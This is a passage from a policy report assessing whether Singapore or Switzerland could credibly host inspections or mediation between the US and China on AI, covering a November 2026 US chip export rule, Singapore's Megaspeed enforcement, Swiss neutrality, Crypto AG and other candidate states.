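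Washington may not allow states to join both, which would be the obvious way to restore the balance. Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, some of them Pax Silica members. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica could not be combined with membership of initiatives whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It didn't name China. Reuters could not establish when the State Department planned to send the letter or whether the wording would change first.

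Kazakhstan is the best guide to how serious the threat is, because it was the only country known to have joined both coalitions. The Tribune still listed it among Pax Silica's 24 signatories in mid-November. This is only weak evidence that Washington will tolerate dual membership, because Kazakhstan, unlike Singapore, has minerals that the United States badly wants.

### The chip rule of November 2026

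The new American rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Two parts of it matter to a neutral host, one covering where chips go and the other covering who uses them.

Under the first part, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department sees an unacceptable risk of diversion in all five countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need the licence if they meet reporting requirements. So two companies in the same Singapore building could face quite different rules, as Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore observed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

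The second part applies everywhere, including in Switzerland. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

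12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

A shared checking centre could easily exceed this limit. The example earlier in the report, which covered sites with a total of a million H100s, needed about 11,400 H100s to re-run samples of the sites' records. That is 15 times the limit, if all the work counted as a service to Chinese companies. Splitting the chips between buildings wouldn't help, because linked data centres count together. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

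In practice, an American official would have to approve a neutral centre in Singapore or Geneva that did much work on Chinese models.

The announcement of the rule described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took as a sign that agencies disagreed over it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. That makes him the official best placed to propose a role for Singapore, but his department helped put Singapore on the list.

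Switzerland fared better, as it isn't among the destinations that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists for the new licences. This is an improvement on the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which left both Switzerland and Singapore out of its group of 18 most trusted partners. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the new rule formally repeals it.

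### Singapore offers to let Americans look

Singapore is on the list largely because so many chips are bought through companies there. In the third quarter of 2024, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, and products physically shipped there for less than 1 per cent (The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*). Most of the difference is ordinary trade, since a company can buy through a Singapore office and have the goods delivered elsewhere, but the same arrangement can hide a buyer who is barred from getting the chips.

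The government had acted on that danger before the rule. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips. The police also began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, over possible false declarations. In June 2025 Singapore helped American officials make an on-site check there.

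Wong responded to the new rule by offering more such checks. On 17 November he said the government knew "exactly" how data centres in Singapore were using the chips that stayed there, and could help American authorities verify it (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). On 23 November the United States moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies. The next day in Canberra, Wong said Singapore was trying to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

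This is useful experience for a country that might one day host inspectors. Singapore has let a foreign agency examine a company on its soil, compared goods with documents and kept its own investigation separate. It has also learned how little an investigator can do without the suppliers' records. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Teo said Singapore had received "very little support and information" from Supermicro, an American server maker. Wong said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming". Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. But if the United States won't share a server maker's paperwork with Singapore, it seems unlikely to hand over the records of a frontier training run.

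The inspections also serve only one of the two powers. American officials would check in Singapore whether Chinese companies were getting American chips, and Beijing has no equivalent arrangement. Singapore can fairly answer that the chips come from the United States, so only the United States has controls on them to evade. But China does control exports of rare-earth minerals. If Beijing asked to check where its minerals went after they reached Singapore, Wong's response would show whether the offer to Washington was a general policy or a favour to one side.

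### Neutral ground for companies

Many AI companies already use Singapore as neutral ground, but Potkin, Kok and Fu reported for Reuters in April 2026 that companies increasingly see the city as a place to keep their distance from the American and Chinese governments rather than as a bridge between them. Chinese founders hope that foreign customers will worry less about Beijing's influence, and American companies can hire engineers there without the difficulties of the US visa system. One investor said clients were reassured that a start-up's intellectual property was beyond either power's control.

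That attracts companies to Singapore but also worries governments. Manus, an AI start-up, moved there from China in 2025, and Meta then bought it. China banned Manus's founders from travelling, according to a Financial Times report cited by Potkin and colleagues. They also quote Chong Ja Ian, a Singapore political scientist, who warns that one or both governments may come to see Singapore as a "grey space" for technology transfers that they forbid. The chip rule shows that the United States already partly sees it that way, and the travel ban suggests that China does too.

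This may not harm Singapore as a place for officials to meet, since diplomats don't leave technology behind, but it would be a problem for a shared laboratory. If Beijing is reluctant to let a start-up's founders leave the country, it is unlikely to send DeepSeek's engineers to work beside Americans.

Singapore's government also has a financial interest in one of the competitors. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, according to Potkin and colleagues. An inspector who found that Anthropic had broken an agreement could reduce the value of Singapore's reserves. Beijing could not be expected to trust Singapore on Anthropic unless GIC sold its stake or the government kept Singaporean inspectors away from the company's records.

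### Bases and armoured vehicles

American forces have used Singapore's bases since 1990 under an agreement that the two countries renewed in 2019 to run until 2035. American warships and patrol aircraft operate from the island, though the United States has no treaty obligation to defend Singapore. A month after the renewal, Singapore signed an upgraded defence agreement with China, and the Chinese and Singaporean navies have trained together.

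China has sometimes shown displeasure with Singapore. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles returning from training in Taiwan and kept them until the following January. Relations recovered, and less than two years after the seizure Singapore hosted a meeting between the leaders of the United States and North Korea, China's ally. Beijing has known about the American bases for decades and still works with Singapore, so the bases alone are not a reason to expect it to refuse a Singaporean host.

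China's behaviour in November 2026 supports this. Six days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, Premier Li Qiang met Wong in Beijing. They discussed international coordination on AI safety and welcomed the completed mapping between the two countries' AI governance frameworks (The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier says China ready to strengthen AI, green development cooperation* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang offered deeper cooperation in both areas the next day. Wong also backed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation, in the same interview where he offered to help American inspectors (CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*).

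Wong says that both Trump and Xi understand Singapore's position, and their officials' conduct suggests that he is right about trade and diplomacy. That conduct is much weaker evidence of whether they would accept Singapore as impartial in inspections. China gives up nothing by cooperating on self-driving cars for a year, and it would also have reason to be friendly if it thought Singapore was moving closer to the United States.

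### Switzerland's sanctions on Russia

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and later froze more than seven billion francs of private Russian assets. The Swiss government said this was compatible with neutrality, and legally it was probably right, because a neutral state's duties concern armies and weapons. Switzerland also refused to let Germany and other countries send Swiss-made ammunition and arms to Ukraine, which annoyed the governments that had welcomed the sanctions.

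Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states. In August 2022 it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral and could not act as a go-between. But it still accepted Switzerland in that role with Georgia, under an older arrangement in which Swiss diplomats represent each country's interests in the other. Switzerland's legal status did not change during this time.

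Switzerland and Singapore both imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, Singapore without waiting for a UN decision, and Russia put both on its list of unfriendly countries. Neither country has therefore stayed out of every dispute between great powers.

China's reaction to the Swiss sanctions on Russia matters more here than Russia's. China sent officials to Geneva for the first AI talks in May 2024 and trade negotiators the following year, so the sanctions evidently didn't stop it from using Switzerland as a venue. It did stay away from the Ukraine peace conference that Switzerland held near Lucerne in June 2024, objecting that Russia was not taking part. The sanctions may have made China more cautious about Swiss judgement, because they show that Switzerland will join Western economic measures when it thinks the case is strong enough. China would have to expect the same if it attacked Taiwan.

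A Swiss popular initiative on neutrality addresses this fear. Its supporters, many of them from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, submitted it in April 2024 with enough signatures to require a national vote. It would write permanent, armed neutrality into the constitution, rule out sanctions against countries at war unless the United Nations requires them, and commit Switzerland to offering itself as a mediator. The government opposed it, arguing that a rigid rule would limit its freedom to act.

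The initiative's ban would matter less for a mediator in the AI race than it seems. It concerns countries at war, so it does not apply to American chip controls while the United States and China are at peace. It also allows measures to stop people from evading other countries' sanctions through Switzerland. This is very close to Wong's position on chips and leaves the same difficulty, because preventing evasion usually helps the country that imposed the restrictions.

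### The machines from Zug

Crypto AG is the case that should most trouble supporters of neutral verification. The company, based in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold encryption machines to governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and arranged for many of its machines to produce codes they could break. More than 100 countries bought the company's machines. Journalists from The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the scheme in 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about it since 1993 and had later benefited from the information.

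Customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, thought Swiss neutrality was part of what they were buying. One customer was Algeria, which mediated the hostage negotiations between the United States and Iran from 1979 to 1981. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence was reading both Algerian and Iranian messages during the talks. The escrow still worked because everyone could see whether the hostages had left.

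A custodian of AI records would need computers without hidden access. Neither China nor the Soviet Union bought Crypto AG's machines, so Beijing was suspicious of such equipment long before the scandal. A Swiss promise that a checking centre had no hidden access would do little by itself to reassure the two powers. Random checks like those nuclear inspectors make on their own equipment would help more, because the powers would not have to rely on Switzerland's word about the machines.

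### Swiss ties to Washington and Beijing

Less than three months after Switzerland hosted the US-Chinese tariff talks of May 2025, Trump imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest he set for any country. Swiss President Keller-Sutter flew to Washington but failed to get it reduced. A deal in November brought the rate down to 15 per cent, after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. Switzerland has also ordered 36 American F-35 fighter jets, which will need American parts and software for decades.

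Hosting evidently did not protect Switzerland from American pressure, which both helps and hurts its credibility. Beijing could see that the Swiss had received no American reward for their help, but also how quickly Washington could hurt them and how much they would offer to make it stop.

Switzerland recognised the People's Republic of China in January 1950, earlier than most Western countries, and in 2014 it became the first country in continental Europe to have a free trade agreement with China. It did not adopt the sanctions that the EU imposed in 2021 on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. Switzerland has also been more even-handed than Singapore on AI supply chains. It is not on The Tribune's list of Pax Silica signatories, which includes neighbouring Germany and two formerly non-aligned states, Finland and Sweden.

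### Whether dependence makes a mediator honest

Critics can argue that no country this exposed to both powers could judge between them. Singapore's data centres run on American chips, about 6,000 American companies operate there by Teo's count, and China is its largest partner for trade in goods. An inspector who knows that a finding could cut off the country's chip supply will be tempted to find nothing. Some suppliers paused or reduced shipments to Singapore soon after the new rule, according to reports cited in The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, though the government said those reports were unconfirmed.

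The opposite argument is that dependence on both sides gives a mediator a reason to be honest. Singapore would lose Chinese trade if Beijing caught it covering up for an American company, and American technology if Washington caught it covering up for a Chinese one. A country with nothing at risk could be careless or favor a friend without losing anything. Kydd similarly argues that parties have more reason to believe a mediator that would itself suffer if one of them cheated.

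Even if Singapore depends equally on both powers, its inspectors can have a reason to hide a violation. Suppose that a Singaporean inspector finds a violation by an American company, and that punishment by either power would do Singapore 10 units of harm. If she reports the violation, there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington will punish Singapore, so the expected harm is 5. If she says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing will find out and punish Singapore, so the expected harm is 3.

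| | Chance of punishment | Cost if it happens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the violation | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Stay silent | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Stay silent, with a reputation worth another 10 to lose | 30% | 20 | 6 |

The last row is the best case for the small trading states. If being caught would also end Singapore's standing as a trusted hub, and that standing is worth as much as the trade with either power, honesty becomes the better choice. Wong often talks about that reputation, which suggests he values it. But the result also depends on discovery, and a hidden training run may never be found.

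In practice, Singapore and Switzerland also don't depend equally on the two powers. The United States can cut off their supply of advanced chips, and China cannot yet replace those chips. Beijing would therefore expect most of the pressure on an inspector to come from the American side.

An agreement can remove much of the temptation by giving the inspector less discretion. If the result of every check went to both capitals at the same time, she could not withhold it. The information barrier described earlier would suit this well, because it produces a simple match or mismatch. Dependence would still matter for questions that need judgement, such as whether a damaged record was an accident. A panel from several countries would be safer than one government for those questions, since the two powers would find it harder to threaten all of them.

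### Other candidates

States other than Singapore and Switzerland have mediated between enemies in recent decades. Qatar hosted the talks behind the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. The UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, and Norway ran the secret channel between Israel and the Palestinians.

| State | Pax Silica | November chip rule | Military ties to the US | Frontier AI ambitions |
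|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding signatory; signed the San Francisco Declaration | New licences, with an exemption for American-owned companies | American forces use its bases | No |
| Switzerland | Not on the list of signatories | Not named | Buying F-35s, but no alliance | No |
| Norway | Signatory | Not named | NATO member | No |
| Qatar | Signatory; signed the San Francisco Declaration | Not newly named, but earlier licence rules apply | Hosts the largest American base in the Middle East | Mainly as an investor |
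| UAE | Signatory; signed the San Francisco Declaration | Separate terms, with an exception for approved companies | Hosts American forces | Builds its own models and very large data centres |

All three are at least as tied to Washington as Switzerland is. The UAE has the most computing power, but it is also the most involved in the AI race. Its researchers train their own large models, and its state-backed investment fund MGX has invested in OpenAI. Qatar has more experience of talking to America's enemies, but that is less useful here because Washington and Beijing are already meeting.

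Norway has the most technical experience, from its work with Britain on checking warheads, but it has had trouble with Beijing. China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident, even though the Norwegian government doesn't choose the winner. This shows that Beijing can quickly withdraw its acceptance of a mediator for reasons unrelated to the mediator's work.

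Switzerland looks like the best of the five for keeping records or hosting a checking centre, because it has stayed out of the American coalition and has the laboratories to support one. Singapore has a better record of bringing Chinese and American AI researchers together and more experience testing models, so it makes more sense as the place to convene talks and design the checks. Using both would also mean neither power had to rely on a single host.

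### What would settle the question

Friendly meetings will not show whether Washington and Beijing accept either country as impartial, because the two powers give up too little by holding them. A licence from the US Commerce Department would be better evidence. If the department allowed a centre in Geneva or Singapore to use the computing power of more than 760 H100s to work on Chinese models, and promised not to revoke the licence during a dispute, the United States would be giving a neutral site something it now denies to ordinary companies. Letting Singapore join WAICO without losing its place in Pax Silica would be a smaller sign of the same kind.

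For China, the equivalent would be to let something valuable leave the country. It could deposit signed records from a DeepSeek training run with a Swiss custodian, or send DeepSeek engineers to Singapore to help design an inspection. Either would be a clear change from stopping the founders of Manus from travelling.

A refusal would be harder to interpret. A government may turn down a Swiss inspector because it distrusts Switzerland or because it doesn't want any inspector. Asking which country it would accept instead would show which reason applies. If Beijing proposed Brazil, for example, it would be objecting to the Swiss, but if it rejected every country, it would be objecting to inspection itself.

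The strongest proof that both powers still accept a mediator as impartial would be one of them accepting a finding it disliked. Singapore may soon provide a small test, because its investigators are trying to establish who ended up using Megaspeed's chips. If they conclude that the chips stayed with permitted users, Washington will have to decide whether to believe them and reconsider the blacklisting. If they publish evidence that the chips went to forbidden Chinese buyers, Beijing will have to decide whether Singapore was enforcing its own laws or doing America's work.
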